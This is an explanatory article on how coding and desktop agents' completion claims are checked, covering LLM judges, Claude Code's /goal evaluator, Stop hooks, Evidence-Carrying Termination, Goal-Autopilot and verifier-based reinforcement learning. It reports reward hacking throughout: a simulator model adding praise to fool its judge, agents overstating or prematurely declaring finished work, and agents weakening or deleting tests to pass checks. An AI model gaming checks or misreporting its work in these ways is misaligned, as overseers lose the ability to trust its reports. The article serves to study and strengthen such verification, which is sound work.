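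Wang and colleagues conclude that knowing what to check matters more than model size, but their evidence is mixed. The trained Judge was hardly better than GPT-5.4 on the desktop tasks, and most of its lead in the average comes from the phone tasks. The phone and web tests used only 100 runs each. On the web tasks, training added just 1.25 points, and more than a third of the verdicts were still wrong. The researchers also excluded runs whose outcome varied when repeated, so the figures describe relatively stable cases.

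A verifier of this kind is riskier on a user's own computer. The Probe's instructions forbid it to save, edit or delete anything, but a wrong click could still damage work that the agent had finished correctly.

### Scorers that reward the claim

If a scorer gives credit for confident wording, training on its scores can teach a model to write confidently without doing better work. Yang and colleagues cite an example from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained a language model to simulate the environments agents work in. Given an agent's action, such as a terminal command, the model predicts what the real system would return. During training, an LLM judge scored each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency.

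The model learned to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both habits raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate. An agent practising in such a simulator could then receive confirmation of something the real system would never have done.

The Qwen team took three measures against this:

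- For some of the training data, a program checked the prediction and returned 0 or 1, whatever the judge thought of the wording. This check had a weight of one tenth in the combined reward.
- The judge's instructions required an exact match wherever only one output could be right, so added praise earned nothing there.
- The judge saw only the predicted output and not the model's reasoning, which might also contain praise.

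The example comes from a simulator, not from a coding agent reporting on its own work, so it shows the mechanism but not how common it is among coding agents. The same incentive exists wherever an evaluator credits an agent's reported successes without checking them.

Yang and colleagues propose scoring the task and the report separately. An evaluator would receive three reports on the same finished work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same task score, but only the accurate one should get a high reporting score. The cautious report is needed because a scorer that penalizes only false claims would favor agents that report very little. In one disputed case, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had not finished one of them. A good correction would identify the unfinished one and keep the claim for the other six. Withdrawing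 the whole claim would hide real progress.

The researchers haven't tested this proposal, and they warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. FaithDetector missed 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims in its test. If those claims share similar wording, training could make that wording more common.

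## Claude Code's completion conditions

FaithDetector checks reports that agents have already delivered. A harness can also have a second model read the conversation each time the agent tries to stop, and send the agent back to work if something is missing. Anthropic added this kind of completion check to Claude Code, its coding agent, in May 2026. Two earlier designs by Anthropic's engineers also dealt with Claude ending long projects too early.

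### Projects declared finished too early

A large programming project doesn't fit in a language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. The harness therefore splits the work into sessions, each starting with no memory of the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes what happened when Claude had to build a copy of the claude.ai website. Claude tried to write the whole application at once and often filled the window halfway through a feature. Later in such projects, Claude would start a new session, find some features already working, conclude that the job was done, and stop.

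Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped early within a session, wrapping up its work when it estimated that it was near its context limit. The engineers called this "context anxiety". Summarizing the older part of the conversation freed space but did not stop the behavior, so the engineers had to end the session and start a new one with written notes on the state of the work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behavior was gone by Claude Opus 4.5 and that the restarts had become "dead weight". These findings are engineers' observations rather than measured rates.

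### A list of features that all start as failing

In the November design, the first session writes a list of everything the finished application should do. For the copy of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing. The entry for the "New Chat" button, for example, has five steps, such as clicking the button and checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar, and a `passes` field set to `false`.

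Each later session builds one feature, tests it in a browser and then changes the field to `true`. The agent may not change anything else in the list, according to notes on the design by the Chinese-language blog Seven Mental. The engineers stored the list as JSON because their models were less likely to overwrite JSON than an ordinary text document. The format doesn't prevent such edits, as the conference organizer AI Engineer points out in its summary of a 2026 talk.

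An agent starting a new session can see from the list that 150 features are still failing, so it has less reason to conclude that the project is complete. But the agent runs the tests and changes the field itself, so each `true` is only its own claim that a feature works. If the agent left a feature off the list in the first session, every field can be `true` while that feature is missing.

### An evaluator that uses the program

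In March 2026, Anthropic published a design by Prithvi Rajasekaran in which a separate agent judges the work. Rajasekaran had found that agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can see it is mediocre.

The harness has three agents. A planner turns a request of a few sentences into a full specification. A generator writes the program, one feature at a time. An evaluator opens the running program in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it. Before each round of work, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what "done" will mean. The agreement for one level editor had 27 criteria. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the generator gets the work back with a description of the faults.

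Rajasekaran asked both this harness and a single agent, each using Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200, according to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a summary of the design. In the single agent's version, the game characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. The harness's version was playable, although a wall blocked the way through one level.

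This comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. There was only one run of each kind, the full harness cost over 20 times as much, and its planner had expanded the request into 16 features. The evaluator also needed several rounds of correction. In early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the work.

The evaluator's individual findings are better evidence. A later run with Opus 4.6 took about four hours and cost $124. The generator built a music-production program and tested it before handing it over, but the evaluator then found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the model can reliably do alone.

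### How /goal decides when to stop

The `/goal` command is a much lighter version of the separate evaluator. It arrived in version 2.1.139 of Claude Code on 11 May 2026, according to Inventive HQ. The user types the command followed by a condition, as in this example from Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*:

`/goal all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean`

The lint step is an automatic search for simple errors and poor style. The command then works as follows:

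1. Claude starts a turn, with the condition as its instruction. A turn can include many tool calls, and it ends when Claude would normally return control to the user.
2. Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default Claude Haiku.
3. The small model answers "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", and gives a short reason.
4. After "not yet met", Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. After "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved. After "impossible", it clears the goal and records it as failed.

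The "impossible" verdict lets a run end with an honest report of failure. According to Anthropic's current documentation, other events can delay the verdict or interrupt the loop.

| Event | What Claude Code does | The goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A background command or helper agent is still running when a turn ends | Skips the evaluation until a turn ends with nothing running | Active |
| Background work has delayed the evaluation for 30 minutes | Asks Claude to read the output and fix or stop anything that is stuck | Active |
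| Claude replies to the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool | Stops the loop and warns the user | Still set |
| The server is overloaded or the connection drops | Retries up to three times, then pauses | Still set |
| The user reaches a usage limit | Pauses | Still set |
| Claude Code can't log in, the credit has run out, the model is unavailable, or the conversation is too long even after summarizing | Stops and names the cause | Cleared |

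Skipping the evaluation during background work makes sense, because the evaluator might otherwise judge a test suite that is still running. The second reminder about background work comes an hour after the first, and later ones come every two hours. If the user is away, Claude Code wakes an idle session for a reminder at most three times.

Unlike these events, a turn limit might count as completion. Anthropic suggests limiting a run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Because the clause is part of the condition, the evaluator could presumably answer "met" after 20 turns even if half the tests still fail, and Claude Code would record the goal as achieved. Users who add such a clause may need to read the evaluator's reason as well as its verdict.

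### What the evaluator can read

The evaluator judges only what Claude has brought into the conversation, including command output and Claude's own statements, because it can't run commands or read files itself. If Claude reports that all tests pass when the output shows two failures, the evaluator can notice the contradiction, but it can't discover a failure in a test that Claude never ran. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives "Finish the project" as an example of a bad condition because Claude can satisfy it just by claiming to have finished.

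Even genuine evidence can be out of date. Suppose Claude runs the tests, which all pass, then tidies up one function and stops. The passing result in the conversation is for an older version of the code, so the evaluator has to detect the later edit and require another test run.

Anthropic presents having a fresh model decide when the work is complete as an advantage. Rajasekaran's design gives only limited support for this, because its evaluator used the program itself. Rajasekaran also warned that separating the worker from the judge doesn't by itself make the judge less lenient. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in more than a third of coding agents' reports, so a judge that relied on Claude's own account would often be misled.

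Repeated evaluation adds to the risk. Suppose the evaluator wrongly returns "met" on 2% of the turns that end with unfinished work. If its errors are independent, the chance that it ends the run too early within 20 such turns is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

### From "the login code is fixed" to a test command

A user whose customers can't log in might type `/goal the login code is fixed`. Claude finds a mistake in how the program compares passwords, corrects it and, without running a test, reports that login works again. The evaluator has a plausible edit and a confident statement to judge by. It may request a test, but the condition doesn't require one.

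Anthropic recommends that a condition include a measurable end state, the check Claude should use to prove it, and anything that must not change along the way. For the login problem, the user could write:

`/goal npm test -- test/auth/login.test.js exits 0, and git status shows that no other test file has changed`

The first command runs the tests in one file, and an exit code of 0 means that they passed. The second lists changed files. Claude now has to run both commands to produce the evidence, and the evaluator can look for their results in the conversation. The condition still leaves several things out:

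- Claude may edit `login.test.js` itself, so it could weaken the test that matters most. If the user forbids changes to every test file, Claude can't add a test for a case that nobody has covered.
- `npm test` runs whatever the project's settings specify, and the condition doesn't protect those settings.
- `git status` shows only changes that Claude hasn't yet committed (saved to the project's history). If Claude commits an altered test file, the file disappears from the list. Comparing the files with the version from before the run would still reveal the change.
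- The customers' problem may be one that the tests don't cover, and the repair may break another part of the program, such as password resets.

A longer condition can close the second and third gaps, and Anthropic allows up to 4,000 characters. Closing the last gap requires better tests or a person who tries to log in. The user should also tell Claude what to do if the tests can't run. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends having the agent stop and report what it tried, what it found, what is blocking it and what it needs from the user.

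### A script instead of a model

Internally, `/goal` is a Stop hook, a check that Claude Code runs whenever Claude finishes responding. Developers can also write their own Stop hooks, which apply to every session covered by the settings file. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes hooks that run a script, and an experimental kind that starts a second agent with access to files and commands.

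For the login problem, a script would run the test command itself. If the tests pass, the script exits with 0 and Claude may stop. If they fail, it exits with 2 and returns a reason, and Claude continues. The decision no longer depends on whether Claude ran the tests or on how a model interprets the conversation.

With most hooks, any exit code other than 0 or 2 lets the action go ahead unless the developer has changed that setting. Test programs commonly exit with 1 when a test fails, so a hook script that runs tests has to turn that 1 into a 2. Otherwise, Claude may stop despite the failure.

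Anthropic's example script for preventing endless loops also limits how well a Stop hook can enforce a test. The script first checks whether a Stop hook has already sent Claude back to work, and if so, it lets Claude stop without running the rest. If a test came after that line, the script would block Claude once and then let it stop on its second attempt, whether or not the code had improved. Without that line, Claude Code overrides the hook after eight blocks in a row with no tool call in between.

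Stop hooks also run when Claude has stopped for a good reason, such as to ask the user a question. If the tests were still failing at that point, the script would send Claude back to work without an answer. A model reading the conversation could take the question into account.

### The same command in Codex

OpenAI's Codex, a competing coding agent, also has a `/goal` command. In one OpenAI example, the goal is to bring the response time of an online checkout below 120 milliseconds for 95% of requests while keeping all the correctness tests passing. Codex should continue if it has only brought the time down from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it gets below 120 but breaks a test.

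Codex has no separate evaluator by default, so the model that did the work compares the goal with the files, test results and other evidence, and then marks the goal as complete. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition. The decision is still a completion claim, although OpenAI's instructions require the model to audit the evidence first.

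Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had released the same command within days of each other but disagreed about what should decide when the work is done. He preferred a separate judge. However, Claude Code's evaluator can only read an earlier benchmark result, while Codex can rerun the benchmark during its audit. Codex also treats running out of budget as a separate state from completion.

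Other harnesses divide the decision differently. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a coding harness that can use the agent's own report, a separate evaluator, or both. A harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026 relies on what its documentation calls "worker self-declaration", according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026), the agent names a command that should prove its work, and the harness runs it and compares the exit code with the expected one. Each check can stop the agent from finishing only once per run. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses a model as the judge but instructs it to run the program itself and accept only results it has observed. The evidence-based verifier in the next section uses fixed rules instead.

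### Evidence that completion gates work

Anthropic's documentation explains how `/goal` works but gives no rate of false passes or false rejections, and nobody seems to have published an independent test of how well it works. Such a test would have to run the same tasks with and without the command and check the results separately.

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes two runs in which an outside loop stopped a research agent from finishing early. In one, the agent had settled on a candidate whose score was not meaningfully different from the baseline's, and the loop made it continue. In the other, the agent tried more combinations but still kept the baseline. These cases show that such a loop can prolong a search, but not that it usually improves the result.

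*Done, But Still Working* (2026) tested eight openly available models on coding tasks with hidden tests. In runs where the agent had run a test and it had passed, the hidden tests still failed about 30% of the time. If a `/goal` condition had required only that the agent's own test pass, even a perfect evaluator would have accepted those runs. The figure may not apply to Claude or Codex, because the study included no leading commercial models and turned off extended reasoning where it could. A project's established test suite may also be a stricter check than a test the agent chose.

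## A verifier that lets an agent stop only with evidence

The evaluator behind `/goal` is a language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the work is done. Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), which Liu published in August 2026, uses a program with fixed rules instead. An agent may end its run with the status COMPLETE only if it links every required part of its answer to a recorded tool result and the program can rebuild the answer from those records.

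### The contract, the ledger and the certificate

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent how much more the shop sold in September than in August. ECT compares three objects to decide whether the agent may report that the task is done.

The contract is a trusted list of what the answer must contain. Here it has one entry, the difference in euros between this shop's September and August sales. The agent shouldn't write the contract, because it could then leave out anything it failed to do.

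The ledger holds the tool results. Whenever a tool returns something, the adapter that connects the tool to the harness adds an entry, called a receipt. In this invented example, the agent has requested three monthly reports:

| Receipt | Month | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | September | €48,200 |
| R2 | August | €41,700 |
| R3 | July | €39,900 |

The certificate is a form with fixed fields, which the agent fills in when it tries to stop. For each entry in the contract, the agent gives a value, cites the receipts that support it, and names the calculation that connects them. Here it claims a difference of €6,500, cites R1 and R2, and names subtraction as the calculation.

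### How the program checks a certificate

The program then works through four questions:

1. Does the certificate contain a claim for every entry in the contract?
2. Is each cited receipt in the ledger, and does it record a valid result rather than, say, an error?
3. Is each receipt in scope, meaning that it covers the right shop and the right month?
4. Does the named calculation, run again on the recorded values, give the claimed value?

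The €6,500 certificate passes. There is one required claim, both receipts exist, they cover September and August, and 48,200 − 41,700 is 6,500.

Suppose the agent mixes up the months, cites R1 and R3, and claims a difference of €8,300. The claim is present, both receipts are genuine, and the subtraction is correct, but the certificate fails only the third check, because R3 covers July. The program therefore doesn't let the agent report completion. The agent can correct the citation and submit a new certificate. Checking only the return status wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the request for July's report succeeded.

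Each check catches errors the others miss. The program would accept €8,300 without the scope check, and without the recalculation it would accept an agent that cited the right two months but wrote €5,600.

The recalculation works only for a fixed set of operations, so it can confirm a difference but not an explanation of why sales rose. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes a related design for questions about software, in which the model proposes evidence and only a program can accept and grade it. The program allows an answer only if the evidence reaches the required grade and no decisive finding is in dispute. In both designs, the model chooses what to investigate but does not decide whether its evidence is sufficient.

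### Frozen runs with planted faults

Liu first tested ECT on recorded runs that the agent could no longer change. The test used 48 synthetic tasks from six families of tool use. Each task had one clean version and eight versions with a planted fault. Accepting a faulty version as complete counted as an unsafe completion. Liu kept 36 tasks for the final test, which gave 288 faulty cases and 36 clean ones.

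ECT accepted none of the 288 faulty cases. The main comparison, the core of an existing termination critic (a component that decides whether an agent may stop), accepted 252 (87.5%).

The critic accepted seven of the eight fault types in each of the 36 tasks, which gives 252 acceptances, and rejected the eighth every time. Because every task gave the same result, the published 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −87.5 to −87.5 percentage points. Its zero width is not a sign of high precision. The critic decided every case through shortcuts in its code, so the 252 acceptances show which faults those shortcuts ignore, not how often a critic would let a real agent stop too soon.

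A second critic, a language model that read the full record of each run, was a stronger baseline. It accepted 56 of the faulty cases (19%), but it also held back 18 of the 36 clean ones. By the formula used earlier for completion claims, its approval multiplies the odds that a run is clean by only about 2.6. The critic used an older model, and FaithDetector's results on single claims suggest that a newer one might do better.

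Liu deliberately chose faults that break the rules ECT checks, so ECT's zero is less impressive than it looks. A program that correctly applies a rule about months will reject every certificate with the wrong month. The result shows that the rules work as intended, but not that they cover the mistakes agents make.

Checks that catch known faults can still miss new ones. *Bounded Loops* tested a set of completion checks on damaged copies of correct work and repaired the checks that let damage through. The repaired checks then rejected all 209 damaged copies in the collection. Without further changes, they accepted 23.3% of new copies damaged in different ways. Liu's second study did include faults new to ECT, but only as a descriptive side result.

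### Runs in which the agent could try again

In the second study, the agent worked live and could respond when a verifier refused to let it stop. Liu fixed the analysis in advance, wrote new tasks and collected 576 runs with four methods. The main results cover 22 tasks, with three random seeds for each. The main comparison was with the same critic, now run inside a faithful copy of the control loop its designers had built for it.

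| | ECT | Critic with its control loop |
|---|---|---|
| Premature stops without supporting evidence | 0 of 66 | 40 of 66 |
| Completions with supporting evidence | 97 of 132 | 92 of 132 |

Premature stops differ by 60.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40.9 to 78.8). But the first row measures almost exactly what ECT forbids. If the program works as designed and the contract is right, an agent can't complete a run without supporting evidence, so the count has to be zero.

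The second row is more informative, because a strict verifier could have reached zero by refusing everything. Liu had decided beforehand that ECT's completion rate should be at most 10 percentage points below the critic's. It was 3.8 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 9.1), which meets that condition but is only weak evidence of an improvement. The agent also recovered from a problem in 18 of the 66 runs in which Liu tested recovery, and 17 of those 18 ended in a supported completion. Even with ECT, 35 of the 132 runs ended without a supported completion.

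On average, an ECT run took 0.9 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds of model time than a run with the critic, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. Over 132 runs, the extra cost was about 32 cents for 40 fewer premature stops, or less than a cent for each stop avoided. The cost per avoided stop would be higher in ordinary use, where agents probably meet far fewer faults than in a test with planted faults.

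All of these results come from one model setup and a small set of invented tasks with simulated tools. Liu released the outcome of every run but not the text of the agent's proposals, so other researchers can recompute the totals but can't rescore the certificates. Nobody has yet reported an independent reproduction.

### When the contract leaves something out

ECT guarantees that the recorded tool results support the claims in the contract, but not that the contract matches the request. If the shop owner meant sales after refunds and the contract specifies only sales, the €6,500 answer passes even though it is wrong.

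In Liu's tests, the contract came with the task, but a shop owner would type only one sentence, and someone or something would have to turn it into a contract. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) studies a gate that has a language model write the contract. Before the work starts, the model divides the goal into steps and gives each step an executable test. The agent reaches the status DONE only if the harness has run every step's test and all have passed. Otherwise the run ends as a stall, an honest failure.

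Deng proves that a run with the status DONE has met its goal, provided that three assumptions hold:

- a test passes only if its condition is true
- the harness never sets DONE without running the tests
- the conditions together imply the goal, or (*g*₁ ∧ *g*₂ ∧ … ∧ *g*ₙ) ⇒ *G*.

In the proof, DONE means every test ran and passed, so every condition is true and the goal is therefore met. ECT's guarantee needs similar assumptions, with the contract in place of the plan.

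The third assumption fails most easily. In an early test, a weak model turned a request for a file called `hello.py` into tests for `hellopy.py`. Given a list of dangerous inputs that a program should reject, it also wrote only a single test for one kind of error. The agent then passed these tests and reported success without meeting the original goal. Deng responded with an audit that compares the plan with the wording of the request before any work begins.

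In the main experiment, three models each attempted 70 coding tasks five times under each of three systems. False success occurred in 10 of the 1,050 runs with Goal-Autopilot (0.95%). The rate was 8.10% with Reflexion, in which the agent reviews its own attempts, and 25.05% with StateFlow, which moves through fixed steps as Goal-Autopilot does but doesn't require a test to pass before DONE.

Goal-Autopilot's major drawback was that it stalled in 928 of its 1,050 runs. It solved none of the tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs. It reported DONE in only five of its 750 runs on those tasks, and all five reports were false. Across all the tasks, about 89% of its DONE reports were true, compared with 53% for StateFlow and 52% for Reflexion.

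The figures don't support Deng's claim that the compulsory tests account for the whole difference from StateFlow. In 866 of the stalled runs, the audit had rejected the plan before the agent did any work. At most 184 runs got past the audit, and the ten false successes are at least 5.4% of those. In a pilot with 35 runs, the audit also blocked seven that would have produced correct code.

A model can also write a requirement that is correct for one set of starting data but wrong for another. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had two DeepSeek models write acceptance programs for web tasks, then reused the programs after changing the starting data. In one task, the agent had to assign an item called Plot B3 to a colleague and leave the item's status unchanged. One program had stored the original status, "Active", as a fixed value. When the item started as "Dormant", the program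 rejected correct work and accepted a wrong change to "Active".

Such errors carried over to the agents' results. Ning and colleagues assigned one program to each of 44 agent runs and let the agent continue from two saved points in the run. In 33 runs, the program had made no mistakes on a set of test outcomes, and the agent delivered correct work from both points in 32 of them. In the other 11, the program had made at least one mistake, and the agent delivered correct work from both points only once. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough that testing a program before relying on it seems clearly worthwhile.

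Users can supply some of the missing requirements. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns corrections such as "clean temporary files before finishing" into lasting rules, with an automatic check where a reliable one is possible. If a check finds a violation, the harness can have the agent revise its reply before the user sees it. A check that lacks evidence returns "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance. In a test with 29 checks and six models, agents followed 54.0% of users' preferences when given the relevant rules as text, and 70.1% when the rules came with explicit criteria and checks. This helps with habits a user has already corrected, but the first request of a new kind still comes without explicit criteria for completion.

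Work shared among several agents is harder still to specify in advance, because new jobs appear along the way. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running record of these jobs, who holds each one and what evidence supports each change. The system accepts a final result only if the approved work covers every required part and no required job remains open. In the meeting task, one agent couldn't close the run while another still had to notify the participants. As in ECT, whether the approved work is correct depends on the checks the developer supplied.

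### When the ledger is wrong or out of date

ECT takes the ledger as given. In the kettle example, the shop's server confirms a return that it never stored. The adapter would record that confirmation, and a certificate that cited it would pass. If the contract required the agent to look up the order after making the request, the program would reject that certificate. So the contract also has to specify which kind of tool result counts as evidence.

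The same applies to the month on a receipt. If the adapter copies the month from the agent's request and the tool returns a different month's figures, the scope check compares the contract with the month the agent requested, not the month it received. *Bounded Loops* calls this kind of flaw self-attestation, because the party being checked supplies the value the check relies on. A second flaw, vacuity, occurs when a check passes because there is nothing to examine. If a rule requires that no test fail, for example, an agent could satisfy it by deleting the tests. The researchers found 47 vacuous checks in a catalogue of agent loops that they had already reviewed and released. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for reporters (published series of court decisions) on its reference list, so it never examined an invented case cited to a reporter that wasn't on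 the list.

A correct receipt can also become outdated. If the agent reads the August figure and a bookkeeper then corrects it, the ledger still supports the old answer. Other designs avoid this by inspecting the final state when the agent tries to stop. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate model receives only the user's instruction and access to the computer, so the agent's confident account of its work can't influence it. The model has to find the file or database that the task names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If it finds a gap, the agent gets up to three rounds to fix it.

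*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea throughout a long task. A manager model chooses the next piece of work and writes down what would count as finishing it. An executor does the work, and an auditor with read-only access inspects the result. The manager can't see the computer, so it has to rely on the auditor's findings and may end the task as DONE only when they cover the original request. The harness also watches for changes during the audit, and if the auditor altered anything, its report can't count as proof of completion.

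In one task, an agent had to give a document consistent heading styles. A heading can look right on the page without having the required style, so the auditor read the document's underlying code and confirmed the style of all 15 headings. ECT could accept such a reading as a receipt, but only if somebody had put it in the contract. The auditor chose the check on its own, but its verdict depends on a model's judgement and lacks the kind of guarantee ECT offers.

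With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, the pass rate on WeaveBench, a test of mixed desktop and command-line work, rose from 51.8% to 80.7%. The system used 2.3 times as many tokens as plain Claude Code with the same model. On Terminal-Bench, the pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2%, with 24% fewer tokens. These comparisons don't show how much the audit contributed, because the system also split tasks into smaller jobs and gave each one a fresh context, among other changes. They also measure how many tasks succeeded, not how many of the agent's DONE reports were true.

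### Whether a gate improves the work

A gate can make an agent's completion claims more trustworthy without helping it complete the task. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compares 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent, using seven models and selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Some gates simply block the agent's first attempt to stop and prompt it to continue. Others use a separate critic that runs the program and returns its findings.

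| | Gain, Terminal-Bench (points) | Cost | Gain, SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse completion, agent rechecks itself | 2.1–6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | 4.1–6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate critic | 5.9–9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9–6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

Costs are given as multiples of the cost without an added check. On Terminal-Bench, the critic produced larger gains and cost less. On SWE-bench Verified, it produced similar gains and cost much less.

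One run shows why a separate critic can help. An agent had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python, and its version passed all the tests the agent had chosen. The critic tried a transaction that made a balance negative, and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the old record format had no room for one. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the benchmark's tests. An agent that rechecks its own work may well repeat the same tests. ECT is similarly limited, because it can establish that the agent's evidence supports the required claims but doesn't test for cases that the contract omits.

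*AgentProofBench* also tested a policy with no gate, in which the harness told the agent, up to two times, to finish the original request and preserve what it had already done. This policy delivered more correct work than either the acceptance programs or a model that judged each result afresh. The gates in that experiment told the agent that its work had not been accepted, but not why. A gate that names the missing evidence might do better, since the agent in the sales example could fix its certificate at once if it learned that R3 was for the wrong month.

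## Training agents on executable checks

Developers can use executable checks to train a model, as well as in completion gates after training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they run a check on thousands of practice attempts and use the results to update the model. The choice of reward affects how well the agent does the task, when it stops and what it reports.

### The training objective

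Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VERLTOOL*, write the objective as

maximize E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀).

Here *x* is a task from the training set and *y* is the model's response. *R* is the score from the check, for example 1 if the answer matches the known solution and −1 if it doesn't, though many systems use 1 and 0. E is the average over tasks and responses. *π* is the model being trained, and *π*₀ is a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *π*'s response probabilities have moved from those of *π*₀, and *β* sets the penalty for that change. With *β* = 0, the objective depends only on *R*.

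A common algorithm for this objective is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the other six less likely, with a weight of −0.25. Some versions also divide these weights by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

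Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) first succeeded in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with the solution or run tests. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), Vissa, Mane and colleagues credit this success to work including Tülu 3 (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### When the reward comes after many tool calls

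An agent's run alternates between the model's output and tool results, unlike the answer to a maths problem, which is a single text. The model didn't write the tool results, so training shouldn't make them more or less likely. Jiang and colleagues exclude them from the loss calculation because including them can destabilize training.

The check usually has to read the final state, so each attempt needs its own copy of the computer or database. Each attempt also gets only one reward for all its actions. If the meeting agent moves the meeting correctly but notifies nobody, the reward of 0 makes both the correct calendar call and the early stop less likely. Training corrects this only over many attempts, as successful ones that include the same calendar call make it more likely again.

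Failed runs also tend to be longer, so they can outweigh successful ones in training. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hy Frontier team on agents that operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, corrects for this. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 10 turns and earns a reward of 1, while another fails in 30 turns and earns 0. Subtracting the ordinary average of 0.5 gives each turn a weight of 0.5 in the successful attempt and −0.5 in the failed one, so the failure outweighs the success by 15 to 5. The team instead weights the average by the number of turns, which gives 10/40 = 0.25. The weights per turn become 0.75 and −0.25, and the two attempts balance at 7.5 and −7.5.

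### Tasks that start at 0 and can reach 1

Writing thousands of checkable tasks by hand is expensive, so the team had language models generate them. Each task has an instruction, a starting state, a reference finished state, and a verifier that reads the final state and returns 0 or 1. Every task has to satisfy the condition

*R*(starting state) = 0 and *R*(reference state) = 1.

If the verifier returned 1 on the starting state, an agent could earn the full reward by declaring the task done without doing any work, and training would reinforce that habit. If it returned 0 on the reference state, it would penalize a correct solution. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take a similar precaution when they generate tasks for tool-using agents. They regenerate any task whose requested change is already in place at the start.

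The condition is necessary but far from sufficient, because it tests only two states. A verifier that returned 1 whenever anything had changed would satisfy it, but would reward an agent for moving the wrong meeting. A verifier that accepted only an exact copy of the reference state, including timestamps, would also satisfy it and would reject almost all correct work.

To make such faults less likely, the team has one model build the environment and the reference state, and another write the verifier from the task's specification without seeing how the first model produced the reference state. Both models can still overlook the same requirement.

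### Finding and repairing faulty verifiers

A second stage therefore tests each verifier on states that its makers didn't plan for. It first splits the verdict into separate requirements, which shows why a state passed or failed, and then applies two kinds of probe:

- A hard negative is a finished state with a plausible mistake added. In the meeting task, one participant's notice might give the old time. The verifier should reject it.
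- An alternative positive is a correct result reached in a different way, for instance with notices sent as calendar invitations. The verifier should accept it.

Practice runs by real agents expose further faults, such as an application that stores a correct result in an unexpected format. A repair can change the setup, the reference state, the verifier or an ambiguous instruction. The repaired task must then pass the original condition and the probes again. A task enters training only if it has no serious setup faults and both kinds of probe support its verifier.

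In an audit by a language model, about 18% of the verifiers that had already met the 0-and-1 condition still didn't match their instructions. Of these, 40% were too strict, 23% contained tests that established nothing, and 19% checked the wrong thing.

Some of these faults do little damage in training. If a verifier accepts all the attempts in a group or rejects them all, the rewards are equal and the team discards the group. A verifier does more damage when it rewards some attempts over others for the wrong reason. If it accepts any run that saved a file, the model learns to stop after saving, whether or not the content is right. The team found that its 9-billion-parameter model picked up such behavior more readily than its 27-billion-parameter model.

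### What the training achieved

The larger model started from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows its success rates before and after training, alongside those of Claude Opus 4.8. OSWorld-Verified and WindowsAgentArena are public tests of desktop work, and OSWorkerBench is the team's own set of 100 long office tasks.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | UI-Mate-27B | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 52.5% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
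| WindowsAgentArena | 47.1% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| OSWorkerBench, whole task | 23.3% | 41.0% | 62.0% |
| OSWorkerBench, partial progress | 52.4% | 76.9% | 81.5% |

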